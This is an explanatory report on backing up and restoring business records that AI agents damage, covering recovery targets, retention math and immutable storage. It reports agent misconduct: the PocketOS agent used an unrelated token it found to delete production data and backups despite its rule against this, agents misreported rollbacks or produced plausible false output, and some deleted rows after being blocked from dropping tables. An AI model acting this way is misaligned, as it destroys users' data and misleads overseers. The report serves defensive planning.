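# Recovering Shared Records After an AI Agent Corrupts Them

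## What it means to recover a shared record

A shared record is data that several people, programs or organizations read and act on, such as a customer database, a code repository or a ledger. Recovering a damaged record means returning it to a known-good state, which is a past or rebuilt version that checks have shown to be correct enough to work from. Companies have long had to do this after fires, disk failures and staff mistakes. AI agents are a new source of damage. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that carries out tasks by itself, using tools that can read and change other systems. If it has write access, it can alter a record much as a clerk would, but faster and often without anyone checking each entry.

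### A distributor and its agent

An invented distributor of pipes and fittings has 240 employees and 3,000 suppliers, and processes about 400 supplier invoices each working day. Its AI agent updates supplier details (addresses, payment terms, bank accounts) when a supplier writes in. It also reads incoming invoices, matches each one to a supplier and posts it to the ledger, and it edits the billing code, which calculates what customers owe. Buyers, accountants and warehouse staff read what the agent writes, and so do other programs, including the weekly payment run that sends money through the bank.

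Similar products already exist. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes an agent that monitors a mailbox for PDF invoices, extracts the data, matches vendors and drafts purchase documents for a person to review. The invented distributor has dropped that review, which allows more freedom than official advice does. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by cyber security agencies from five countries, recommends agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. One of its warning scenarios, though, involves a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, whose outputs other agents have come to trust.

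Agents get such work wrong. *OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 420 office tasks across seven business functions, including finance and procurement, in a simulated company. Agents passed a task only if both their answer and the resulting database were right. Across 124 combinations of model and software set-up, the pass rate ranged from 22.6% to 76.4%, with a median of 67.9%. A firm that picks easy tasks and a good model should do much better than these benchmark results, but at 400 invoices a day, even one wrong posting in a thousand would mean two errors in a five-day week.

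### Three kinds of damage

Suppose the agent deletes the whole supplier table while clearing out duplicates. This is a loud deletion because the invoice screen stops working within minutes, somebody phones IT, and everyone agrees on when the damage happened.

Silent corruption is a wrong change that raises no error and looks like ordinary data. For example, the distributor's agent mistakes two separate suppliers, Dale Valves and Dale Valve Services, for duplicates and merges them, keeping the second one's bank account. The merged entry has a real name, a real address and a valid account number, so it passes every automatic check.

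The last kind happens outside the organization. On Friday the payment run sends Dale Valves' money to Dale Valve Services. The payment is an external side effect, a result of the agent's action outside the systems the distributor controls. An email to a customer and a figure in a tax return are also external side effects. Restoring the ledger to its state before the payment does not bring the money back, and it adds a new error because the ledger would then lack a payment that took place.

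Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set out three requirements for exact restoration. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever restores it must already have the authority to write that state back without another person's help. And no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A deleted table can meet all three requirements, but a payment fails the last one however good the backups are. They also labelled 536 tools that agents can call, and put 115 of the 203 that do more than read in the least reversible class. These labels are drafts. One of the two researchers reviewed 148 of them with AI help and disagreed with 73, choosing a less reversible class in 67 of those cases.

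A mistake can become a different type of problem over time. The Dale merger was silent corruption from Monday to Friday, then had external effects with the first payment run.

Silent corruption is the hardest of the three to recover from. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter on how its engineers protect stored data, reviews 19 data recovery efforts at the company. The most challenging involved low-grade corruption or deletion that staff discovered weeks to months after the faulty software went live. Recovery is harder partly because work continues in the meantime. At the distributor, the agent posts new invoices against the merged supplier, an accountant approves payments from it, and a buyer adds up the purchases and asks for a volume discount that neither company owes. Both people act sensibly on what the record shows. Splitting the two Dales apart again corrects the supplier table but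 not the invoices, the payments or the discount request.

Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, gives an example of how such an error starts. An agent asks a database how many accounts meet some condition, and the database returns its default page of 100 rows along with a total of 343. If the agent reports 100, it has run a valid query and produced a believable but wrong number, which someone may then save and reuse.

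The agent's own account of its work does not offer much warning either. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of 22 documented incidents over eight weeks in one continuously running agent system, uses the term "fail-plausible" for cases in which the system turned an internal error into false output that was coherent and fit the context. A conventional program tends to stop or print a code when it hits an error, but a language model given the same error can produce a fluent paragraph that gives the reader no reason to look further.

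Then there are the backups, which copy whatever is there. Every copy that the distributor makes after Monday morning contains the merger, faithfully preserved.

### From the last good copy to the restart

A snapshot is a copy of the data at one moment. A backup is a copy that is stored apart from the running system and can be put back into use. Google distinguishes backups from archives because an application can load a backup, while an archive serves auditors and may take a week to retrieve. The distributor takes a snapshot every night at 02:00, stores it separately as a backup, and keeps each backup for five weeks. The calendar below shows the Dale merger.

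| Moment | When | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Last good copy | Monday 2 March, 02:00 | The nightly snapshot runs, with both suppliers intact |
| First wrong change | Monday 2 March, 10:00 | The agent merges the two suppliers |
| Discovery | Thursday 26 March, 14:00 | Dale Valves phones to ask why nobody has paid it |
| Restart | Friday 27 March, 10:00 | Staff reopen the ledger from a restored copy |

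Planners set two targets for a calendar like this. The recovery point objective is the maximum amount of recent work, measured in time, that an organization accepts losing. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it in its contingency planning guide as a point in time before the disruption to which the data can be recovered, but people usually quote it as a duration. The recovery time objective is the longest time an organization accepts being without the service. The distributor has set both at 24 hours, and nightly snapshots seem to fit the recovery point objective well.

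For a loud deletion they do fit. Had the agent wiped the supplier table at 10:00 on 2 March, staff would have gone back to the 02:00 copy and lost eight hours of work. The merger happened at the same minute, yet going back to the same copy now costs 24 days and 12 hours:

work lost = (first wrong change − last good copy) + detection delay = 8 hours + 24 days 4 hours

Detection delay is the time between the first wrong change and its discovery. In this case it covers more than 7,000 invoices, nearly all of them correct. The backups ran as scheduled, but the firm still missed its recovery point objective by a factor of 24. Hourly snapshots would have cut the eight hours to less than one but would not have shortened the 24 days. If the firm had kept its backups for only two weeks, it would have lost the last good copy on 16 March, ten days before the phone call.

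The recovery time objective misleads in a different way. The distributor met its 24-hour target because the ledger was out of use for only 20 hours. But the clock started only when staff took the ledger offline. For more than three weeks before that, the system was up and responding quickly, but its records were wrong. After the restart, someone still has to re-enter the missing invoices, and NIST's guide counts that work toward the total downtime an organization can tolerate. The guide ties its contingency strategies to availability, so they address systems that stop, but a system keeps running after an agent's silent error.

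A replica, finally, is a live copy that follows every change to the original, including wrong ones. Firms run replicas so that a second server can take over when the first one fails, and they work well for that. Google calls replication a "classic but flawed" answer when a team is asked whether it has a backup, because systems that keep replicas in sync push a corrupt row to every copy, probably before anyone can isolate the problem. The distributor's replica had merged the two Dales within seconds.

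GitLab's *How we used delayed replication for disaster recovery with PostgreSQL* (2019) describes a partial exception, a replica that the code-hosting company deliberately ran eight hours behind the original. If staff notice a bad deletion within eight hours, they can halt the replica before the deletion reaches it. An error that takes 24 days to surface will already have reached the replica, and GitLab lists silent corruption among the cases that call for a backup in separate storage. The article also explains point-in-time recovery, in which staff load a snapshot and then reapply the database's log of later changes up to a chosen moment. At the distributor, this could recover the changes made between 02:00 and 10:00 on 2 March. Recovering later changes is harder, because after 10:00 the log contains both the merger and the good invoices, mixed together.

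### What has to exist beforehand

Almost all of this recovery depended on work done before 26 March. Nobody can take a snapshot of 2 March three weeks later. Unless the system logged the old bank account number when the agent overwrote it, the number survives only in whatever copies the firm kept. Vanlightly writes in *Remediation*, an essay on what follows an agent's mistakes, that without controls set up in advance, "there may be nothing left to reverse".

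Permissions also need to be arranged in advance, which is why the word "already" matters in Waghmare and Sufi's second requirement. A technician who can read the backup but needs a signature from somebody on holiday to write it back cannot restore anything that afternoon. Somebody also needs the authority to switch off the agent, hold Friday's payment run and decide whether the firm will give up 24 days of entries or spend a week untangling them. Two department heads who first discuss this during the incident may well disagree. The agent's own advice about recovery can be unreliable. Vanlightly recounts how a coding agent that had deleted a production database told its user that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked.

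The distributor may also want promises from other organizations. Its bank might agree to try to recall a payment, its software supplier to hand over old logs or pull a copy from its own backups, and perhaps another firm to process urgent orders while the ledger is down. NIST's guide lists service-level agreements with vendors and reciprocal agreements with other organizations among the recovery methods to consider. A supplier has more reason to make such promises while it is still trying to win the contract. A recovery arrangement is pre-agreed when the storage, logs, permissions, authority and outside promises were all settled before anyone knew which record would go bad.

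### Rollback as shared infrastructure

Every arrangement so far belongs to one firm and its contracts. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes a wider approach called agent infrastructure, meaning technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents that shape how they deal with the world, much as traffic lights shape driving without retraining the drivers. One component, rollback infrastructure, would void or undo an agent's actions. It consists of a mechanism for rollbacks and an interface through which people can perform or request them.

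Chan and colleagues see several uses for rollback. If an agent malfunctions or an attacker hijacks it, a standard process could reverse what it did. If a malicious message spreads from agent to agent, taking over each one that reads it, the channel's administrators could withdraw the message. Rollback could also make two people willing to let their agents trade, on condition that the sale is reversed if an independent third party finds that one agent tricked the other. The distributor might have a standard way to ask the bank to return the Dale payment as an agent's error.

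Chan and colleagues give two precedents for undoing an action. Banks void fraudulent transactions, and social media companies take down content. They add that US federal law lets consumers dispute fraudulent credit card charges. In both precedents, a single intermediary controls the account entry or post that needs to be undone, but nobody has that control over an email in a customer's inbox. The takedown is also a weaker precedent than the voided payment because it removes the post but not what readers learned from it. Waghmare and Sufi put deliberate delivery of content to outsiders in their least reversible class, even when the sender can delete the stored message.

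Chan and colleagues acknowledge several limits of rollbacks besides moral hazard. Nobody can undo physical harm done by an agent that operates a robot, so such harm has to be prevented or compensated for instead. Businesses may resist having to undo agents' actions, since an online merchant, for example, cannot forecast demand if orders are reversed at unpredictable rates. Governments might then have to step in. Checking and approving rollback requests also takes human or AI labour. Finally, they note that rollback mechanisms do not settle when an action should be undone.

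Chan and colleagues also argue that rollbacks, unlike a communication protocol, are immediately useful even if few organizations adopt them. That seems right for the distributor's own ledger and code. It is much less true of the payment to the wrong Dale, because reversing it requires the bank or the recipient to cooperate, and they expect those parties to resist.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents' persistent memory and state, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. That count includes mechanisms that just revert a stored fact or compensate for a half-finished task. Mechanisms that undo a payment or another outside effect were even rarer. The survey covers research on agents rather than database products, and ordinary databases have offered point-in-time recovery for years, so the figure is weak evidence of what the distributor could buy to protect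 its own ledger.

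## Estimating the damage to plan for and setting recovery targets

The distributor chose its two 24-hour targets with broken servers in mind. To set better targets for an agent, it needs to estimate how often agents damage what they edit, how bad the damage is and how long it stays hidden. Published tests give rough estimates of frequency and severity but almost no information on how long damage stays hidden, so the distributor has to estimate that from its own history.

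### Twenty edits of the same document

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, April 2026) reports the fullest measurement, using a test called DELEGATE-52. The three Microsoft researchers built the test from 310 work environments in 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and programming. Each environment has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), a larger set of related files that the work does not require, and five to ten editing tasks.

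Each task is a pair of edits in which the second should undo the first. In one accounting environment, the model splits the ledger of the non-profit Hack Club into a file for each expense category. Then, in a new session with no memory of the split, the same model merges the files back into a single ledger in date order. The researchers need no answer key because they can compare the result with the original. They chained ten of these round trips, for 20 interactions in total, and tested 19 models from six developers.

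The researchers compared documents by meaning. For each field, they wrote a program that breaks a document into its parts and scores how many are intact. In a recipe, rewriting 200 g of butter as 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot. A score of 100 means that every part is intact.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 interactions | Runs with at least one large error |
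|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

The three best models lost an average of about 25% of the content, and all 19 models lost an average of 50%. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it still scores at least 98 after 20 interactions. Python code was the only field in which most models reached that mark, with 17 of the 19 doing so. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, was ready in 11 of 52 fields.

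A short trial would have missed much of this damage. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored about the same after two interactions (91.5 and 91.1) but ended at 48.3 and 64.1. Scores were also lower on longer documents. GPT 5.4 finished at 91.4 on 1,000-token documents and 59.9 on 10,000-token ones.

A model would usually return the document almost intact for several rounds and then lose 10 to 30 points or more in a single one, so the averages wrongly make the loss look like slow decay. Losses of at least 10 points in one round account for about 80% of the total. So a firm should plan to recover from an occasional bad edit that ruins a large part of a document, and it should want a copy from just before that edit. Weaker models mostly dropped content, which a reader may notice, but the leading models mostly kept the content and silently corrupted it.

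The researchers let four GPT models read files, write files and run code, and all four scored lower than they did without these tools, by an average of 6 points. GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3. Laban told VentureBeat that models cannot yet write reliable programs on the fly for so many kinds of file, so they fall back on reading and rewriting the whole file. He recommends tools built for specific tasks, such as a function that moves one entry in a ledger.

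How much of this applies to the distributor depends on how its agent writes records. If the agent posts an invoice through a database call that adds one row, the other rows stay as they were, even if the model is poor. If it exports the price list to a file, rewrites the file and loads it back, it can damage every row. DELEGATE-52 measures something close to the second method, which the distributor can easily forbid.

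After the paper drew attention, the researchers clarified their findings in Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It puts the loss over 20 interactions at 19% to 34% for strong models, and the loss for Python at under 1%. It describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human intervention, and says production systems can reduce the damage through verification loops, orchestration and domain-specific tools. That is plausible, but the note gives no measurements from a production system, and Microsoft sells such systems.

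A firm can run the same kind of test on its own records. Laban told VentureBeat that this requires a set of reversible tasks typical of the firm's work, a parser for its documents and a function that compares two parsed versions. His team could reuse existing parsing libraries for 30 of the 52 fields.

### Newer models and the value of checking

Newer versions have since replaced the models at the top of that table. Laban and colleagues expected fast progress because the scores of OpenAI's models on their test rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between GPT 4o and GPT 5.4. On a different test, of spreadsheet editing, *When Jev Helps and Hurts* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol completed 87.86% of the tasks, which means it still failed about one in eight.

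The test closest to the distributor's situation is Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting*, from July 2026. Toloka, which sells evaluations of AI systems, gave agents 711 tasks in simulated business systems for airlines, logistics, manufacturing and three other lines of work. Agents passed a task only if the database ended in exactly the right state. GPT-5.5, tested in April and May, passed about 66%. The GPT-5.6 models, tested in July, passed 57% to 62%, although they beat GPT-5.5 on most public benchmarks. Toloka cannot rule out that a hidden change in OpenAI's service between the two test periods contributed to the lower scores.

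The newer models often found the right information, took the right action and then kept going. The share of runs that left extra records in the database rose from 7% to between 10% and 12%. For the distributor, an extra record might be a second posting of the same invoice. About nine times in ten, the agent did not read the record back after its last change. An upgrade can make matters worse, so a firm should estimate its error rate again whenever it changes models.

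Two studies from September 2026 describe other ways capable models change things they should leave alone. *When Models Edit Too Much* tested models on programs with a known small fix. GPT-5.5, at high reasoning, repaired 82% of them at the first attempt, but its unnecessary changes were more than four times as large as those of Claude Opus 4.7. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, researchers falsely told agents that their finished work was wrong. Rates of over-correction ranged from 12.5% to 60.1% across models, and Claude Opus 5 damaged correct work in 11.5% of runs even though it had recovered the evidence that the work was correct. An agent that updates supplier details whenever a supplier writes in will also receive mistaken complaints.

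Checking helps against some of these errors. *RevGuard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer that turns an instruction into a fixed contract, tied to one version of a document, and commits only the exact edit that the agent previewed. When the researchers injected faults in a comparison across models, the contract methods committed none of them, while each unprotected method committed more than a hundred. They tested only small edits to documents in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and say the layer does not establish whether an edit is factually correct. It would not have stopped the Dale merger, because the agent would have previewed the merger and then committed it as previewed.

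Judging whether an edit is right is harder, and adding a checker can make results worse. *When Jev Helps and Hurts* tested a separate component, Jev, that handles the verification step in spreadsheet work. With Jev, GPT-5.4 mini improved from 60.00% to 66.43%, but GPT-6.1 Sol fell from 87.86% to 81.07%, and the four other models tested also scored lower. These results qualify Microsoft's confidence in verification loops. The distributor should measure its agent with and without the checker before counting on an improvement.

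Databases also differ in how much of the damage they can undo. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) tested small open models on nine database systems, using tasks with traps such as an ambiguous request to clean up test data. Under default settings, the share of runs that permanently lost protected rows ranged from zero on Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before anyone empties or drops a table, to about 15% on MySQL and SQLite. The choice of model mattered about as much, with rates from 3.0% to 16.8%. In 215 of the 392 runs with a loss, the agent destroyed only a backup copy stored beside the original table. Because these figures come from weak models facing deliberate traps, they are a better guide to which arrangements fail than to how often a firm will lose data.

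### Counts of real incidents

Ideally, a planner would have a count of real incidents to compare with these experiments. At least two counts come with a stated method. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 602 candidate reports from 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories and court records. Merging duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026, each with a source and a supporting quotation. A generative AI system acted in 336 of them, and a real party suffered harm in 81 of those. The rest are mostly vulnerabilities and demonstrations by researchers.

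The distributor is concerned about failures that involve no attacker. The registry contains 92 records of such failures, 87 of them with real harm, but these include autonomous machines as well as software. Of the 92, 38 involve generative agents that acted on their own, and 34 of those caused harm. Kumar and colleagues warn that none of these numbers is a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents were running and the counts depend on who chooses to publish. Their entries on reversibility and financial loss were too sparse to analyse. Their employer sells security products for agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest.

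*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) reports a much larger number, 695, drawn from 3,754 records in two public repositories of AI incidents. It includes any incident in which an agent caused a failure or harm in its dealings with people, and many of these have nothing to do with corrupted records. The gap between 38 and 695 comes largely from what each team counted.

Both counts probably understate silent corruption, by an unknown factor, because a deleted production database makes the news but a firm that finds a wrong bank account after a month and quietly corrects it tells no one. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* reports 188 cases of agents causing damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data security, so a planner should treat its list as leads to check individually. The distributor can use any of these collections to find scenarios to plan for, but not to estimate its own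 error rate.

### An error rate from the firm's own records

The distributor can estimate its error rate by checking a sample of the agent's postings against the original invoices. If a sample of *n* postings contains no mistakes, the true error rate is below 3/*n* with about 95% confidence. A sample of 300 with no mistakes therefore supports a claim of fewer than one error in a hundred. Supporting a claim of fewer than one in a thousand takes 3,000 postings with no mistakes, which is seven and a half working days of invoices and about 150 hours of checking at three minutes each.

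The average number of undiscovered errors in the ledger equals the number of new errors per day multiplied by the mean detection delay in days. If errors take 20 days on average to surface, the ledger contains about six undiscovered errors on a typical day at an error rate of one in a thousand, and about 57 at one in a hundred. Halving the delay reduces this number as much as halving the error rate does.

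Staff do not know which entries are wrong, so they cannot count only those. When an error surfaces, they may have to check everything the agent has written since the last good copy. At 400 invoices a day, that is about 5,700 entries after 20 days.

### How long to keep copies

The last good copy can be almost one snapshot interval old when the agent makes its mistake, and it then ages until somebody notices. A clean copy is therefore certain to survive only if

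retention period ≥ detection delay + one snapshot interval

The Dale merger had a delay of 24 days and 4 hours, so with nightly snapshots the firm needed to keep backups for a little over 25 days. It kept them for five weeks, which was enough, but on the afternoon of the phone call the good copy had only ten and a half days left. Anyone who discovers an error should therefore suspend the deletion of old backups immediately. The retention rule also depends on nobody deleting the copies early, as a coding agent at the software company PocketOS did when it erased a production database and the backups stored with it.

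A built-in undo feature has a retention period too, often a very short one. ClickHouse, one of the databases that Kaya and colleagues tested, lets an administrator bring back a dropped table for 480 seconds by default. Staff may notice within eight minutes that a table they use all day is missing, but they are unlikely to notice the loss of last year's archive that quickly. The researchers ran their recovery seconds after each mistake. In a separate experiment, they made a backup following each vendor's minimum instructions and undid every loss of protected rows on four database systems. Nobody had done any legitimate work between the backup and the mistake, which is the easiest case for a restoration.

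Nobody knows the next delay in advance, so the firm has to choose a retention period that is long enough most of the time. The simplest assumption is that delays follow an exponential distribution. Every hidden error then has the same chance of coming to light each day, about 5% if the mean delay is 20 days, however long it has already been hidden. The probability that the clean copy is gone by the time of discovery is

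P(no clean copy) = e^(−(retention − interval) / mean delay)

Ignoring the one-day interval, 30 days of retention fails in e^(−1.5), or about 22%, of cases, and 90 days fails in e^(−4.5), or about 1%. Including the interval raises the first figure to 23% and barely changes the second. Solving the same formula for the retention period shows that the firm needs 20 × ln(100) + 1, or about 93 days, to keep failures to 1%.

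The weak point is the assumption that an error has a constant daily chance of being discovered. An unpaid supplier complains within weeks, but an error that no supplier or customer has a reason to complain about, such as a small overpayment, may go unnoticed until the annual audit. If nine errors in ten surface after 10 days on average and the rest after 110, the overall mean is still 20 days.

| Retention | Clean copy gone, exponential delays | Clean copy gone, longer tail |
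|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 50% | 31% |
| 30 days | 22% | 12% |
| 90 days | 1.1% | 4.4% |
| 180 days | 0.01% | 1.9% |
| 365 days | practically never | 0.4% |

With the longer tail, short retention looks better because most errors surface quickly, but 90-day retention is four times as likely to fail. Reducing the chance of failure to 1% takes about eight months of copies instead of three. A firm that knows only its average detection delay cannot tell which column applies to it.

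The distributor may not know its average delay very well either. Suppose it finds ten past data errors in its files, most of them made by staff, with a mean delay of 20 days. Even if the exponential assumption holds, the 95% confidence interval for the true mean runs from 12 to 42 days. If the true mean is 42 days, about 12% of errors will be found too late for 90-day retention. The files are also biased towards short delays, because they include only errors that somebody has found, and the slowest ones are still hidden. Looking only at errors made more than a year ago reduces that bias. Google's hardest recoveries also followed late discoveries, which is a reason to lean towards planning for longer delays.

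The distributor could retain 400 days of history with about 54 full copies instead of hundreds by keeping nightly copies for 35 days, then one a week up to day 100 and one a month up to day 400. Because the older copies are further apart, old errors take more work to repair. If an error is found nine months after it occurred, the last clean copy may be up to a month older than the error, and staff then have to re-enter up to another month of good work. The formula also has to use this monthly interval, so 400 days of retention covers detection delays of roughly 370 days, enough to reach an annual audit.

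### Ranking the records

It makes more sense to rank records by how much depends on them and how fast they change than to apply the strictest targets to everything, which would waste money.

To find out what depends on a record, staff can list the people and programs that read it, then work out the first effect a wrong value could have outside the firm and how soon it could happen. A wrong bank account sends money to the wrong company at the next Friday payment run. A mistake in the billing code puts wrong amounts on every customer's bill. A wrong product description might annoy a buyer.

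How useful an old copy is depends on how fast the records change. If a tenth of the 3,000 suppliers change banks each year, the firm makes slightly more than one change per working day, and a month-old table of bank accounts is nearly right. A month-old ledger is missing more than 8,000 invoices. Long delays therefore do less harm to slow-changing records, provided that nothing irreversible happens in the meantime. The distributor might replace its single pair of 24-hour targets with the following.

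| Rank | Records | Recovery point | Recovery time | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ledger, supplier bank accounts, billing code | 1 hour | 8 hours | 400 days |
| 2 | Supplier addresses and payment terms, price lists | 24 hours | 24 hours | 100 days |
| 3 | Product descriptions, internal notes | 24 hours | 1 week | 35 days |

The one-hour recovery point limits the loss from a loud failure to about 50 invoices, which one person can re-enter in two and a half hours. A 24-hour point would allow the loss of 400 invoices, or 20 hours of typing. The recovery time of 8 hours is based on a judgement of how long buyers and accountants can work from paper. Clearing houses and payment systems aim for two hours, but a pipe distributor would gain little from the extra cost. For the third rank, the firm accepts having no clean copy after perhaps one silent error in six, because somebody can rewrite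 a product description.

Records in the same database usually share its snapshots, so the strictest rank in a database in effect sets the schedule for all of it. If the supplier addresses are in the same database as the bank accounts, the addresses get hourly copies even if they don't need them.

A silent error in a record that changes every day will usually exceed the recovery point, as the Dale merger did, but the distributor can still decide how much re-entry it is willing to do. Suppose four people can spend a week on it after the ledger reopens. At three minutes an invoice, their 160 hours cover 3,200 invoices, or eight working days of postings. The Dale merger stayed hidden for more than 18 working days. Unless staff can separate good entries from bad without retyping, the distributor needs to find ledger errors within eight working days. With a mean detection delay of 20 calendar days,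 it will often miss that deadline.

### What an agent may write without approval

The firm can now use these targets to decide which changes need a person's approval. An agent may write to a record without approval if, given the firm's actual delays, a clean copy will still exist, staff can redo the work in the time allowed, and somebody is likely to notice an error before it takes effect outside the firm.

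Bank accounts fail the last condition. If detection delays are exponential with a mean of 20 days, 82% of the errors that the agent makes on a Monday are still hidden when the payment run starts on Friday. Longer retention doesn't help with that. Approving each change takes little work, because there is only about one a day. The billing code is similar. Models are at their best with code, but one wrong line reaches every customer, and a few edits a week are easy to review.

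Product descriptions and internal notes pass easily, and so do most address changes, so the agent can write to those alone.

Re-entering ledger records takes too long at current delays, so in principle the agent should not post to the ledger unsupervised. But checking 400 invoices a day at one minute each would take a person 6 hours and 40 minutes, which leaves little reason to use the agent. A reasonable compromise is to require approval for the largest invoices and for any from a supplier whose details changed recently, and to let the agent post the rest. The second condition would have sent both Dales' invoices to a person for approval from the first day.

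Approval works only if the approver sees the change itself rather than the agent's summary of it. The agent would have summarized the Dale merger as the removal of a duplicate. In at least 20% of the damaging runs that Kaya and colleagues recorded, the agent left no usable account of its actions, usually because it ran out of turns before reporting. The approver should see the old and new values from the database next to the supplier's letter or invoice.

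The database also has to enforce the limit, because an instruction to the agent will not. Kaya and colleagues gave agents accounts with the reduced permissions that vendors recommend. On PostgreSQL, these permissions stopped agents from dropping or emptying tables but still let them delete rows, and the loss of original rows stayed at 4.9%, the same as with full permissions. When the database stopped them from emptying a table, some agents deleted its rows instead. A firm that wants approval for bank account changes therefore has to remove the agent's permission to change that column and let it write proposed changes to a separate table, from which a person copies them.

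The limits can be looser when errors are found sooner. If regular comparison with bank and supplier statements cut the mean delay in finding errors from 20 days to two, only about 14% of Monday's errors would still be hidden on Friday, and staff would usually find ledger errors well within eight working days. The agent could then post most invoices alone. Bank account changes would still need a person, because one misdirected payment in seven is too many.

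## Keeping copies that an agent cannot alter or delete

A coding agent erased PocketOS's production database and backups on 24 April 2026. Car rental firms use PocketOS's software for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, and Railway, the company that hosted the database, each published an account. Some news reports date the deletion to 25 April, but Crane's account and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page give the 24th.

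### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Crane reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test set-up separate from the production systems that customers use. When a credential (a password or key) did not match the one the system expected, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway stores a database.

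To delete a volume, a program needs an API token, a string of characters that lets it send commands to a service. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single command, and Railway's system carried it out without requiring confirmation. The volume held the production database, and Railway stored the volume's backups on the same volume, so both were deleted within nine seconds.

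When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the command would affect only staging, though that may not be why it acted. It also quoted the rule it had broken, which prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them.

The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails, and restored the service from the old copy. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the rest of the data.

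Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's post of 27 April announcing that the deleted data had been recovered. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the customer has all its data back. Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" of every database, whether or not the customer sets up backups, but Abdelwahab does not say which copy Railway used for this recovery.

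Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab says that Railway offered tokens limited to one project or environment, but that the set-up process did not make this option obvious and Crane's token covered the whole account. Crane thought the backups were gone, while Abdelwahab says the deletion made them look unavailable. PocketOS could not have counted on the backups still existing, because it didn't know that Railway had other copies and Railway had not promised to use them.

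Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports a similar mix-up in July, when an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and backups saved only part of the data. An agent can do anything that the credentials it can read allow, whether or not the owner intended it. The distributor should therefore protect its copies on the assumption that its agent will one day find an administrator's key.

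### Delayed deletion

Railway first responded by delaying deletions made through its API by 48 hours, as it already did for deletions in its web dashboard (*Changelog #0288*, published 1 May 2026). It has also started delaying the deletion of backups.

When somebody deletes a volume on Railway, the system schedules the deletion for 48 hours later and emails the administrators, according to Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*. If an administrator cancels, the system clears the deletion time and restores the volume. Otherwise, another process destroys the data. However, the published code deletes the volume immediately if the request does not ask for a delay. A customer should therefore ask its supplier which routes skip the delay and who can use them.

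Delayed deletion protects data if somebody notices the deletion before the delay ends. Crane noticed within minutes, so it would have saved PocketOS's data. It is less reliable over a weekend. If the distributor's agent deleted a volume at 18:00 on a Friday, the data would be gone by 18:00 on Sunday, possibly before anybody had read the email.

Delayed deletion also doesn't protect against changes other than deletions. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help on Railway's forum after accidentally replacing a database volume. The reply pointed to the 48-hour window in case the user had deleted the old volume, but offered no such window if the user had wiped it. The Dale merger was an ordinary edit to a row, so it would not have triggered the delay.

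### Retention locks

An immutable backup gives firmer protection because nobody, including administrators, can change or delete it before a set date. It usually relies on write-once storage, which accepts new data but does not let anyone alter or delete existing data until a retention lock expires.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers copies that an agent cannot alter or delete in its S3 file storage. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* explains that S3 keeps every version of a file and that a lock protects one version. If an agent uploads a corrupt file under the name of a locked backup, S3 adds it as a new version and keeps the old one intact. If the agent tries to delete the locked version, it gets an error.

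The outcome is more confusing if the agent's delete command does not name a version. The storage reports success and puts a "delete marker" on top of the file, so the backup appears to be gone although the locked version is still underneath. Staff who do not know this may give up on a good copy, much as Crane did when the backups seemed lost. Similarly, a restoration script that always loads the latest version could load the agent's corrupt upload, so it should select a version by date.

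AWS offers two kinds of lock. In one, governance mode, users with a special permission can lift the lock or delete the copy early. They must also include an extra instruction in each request, but the AWS web console adds it by default. Governance mode stops an agent with ordinary permissions but not one that has found an administrator's key, so the backup is not strictly immutable.

In compliance mode, nobody can delete the locked version or shorten its retention period, not even the root user, who otherwise controls everything in the account. The only way to delete it early is to close the AWS account.

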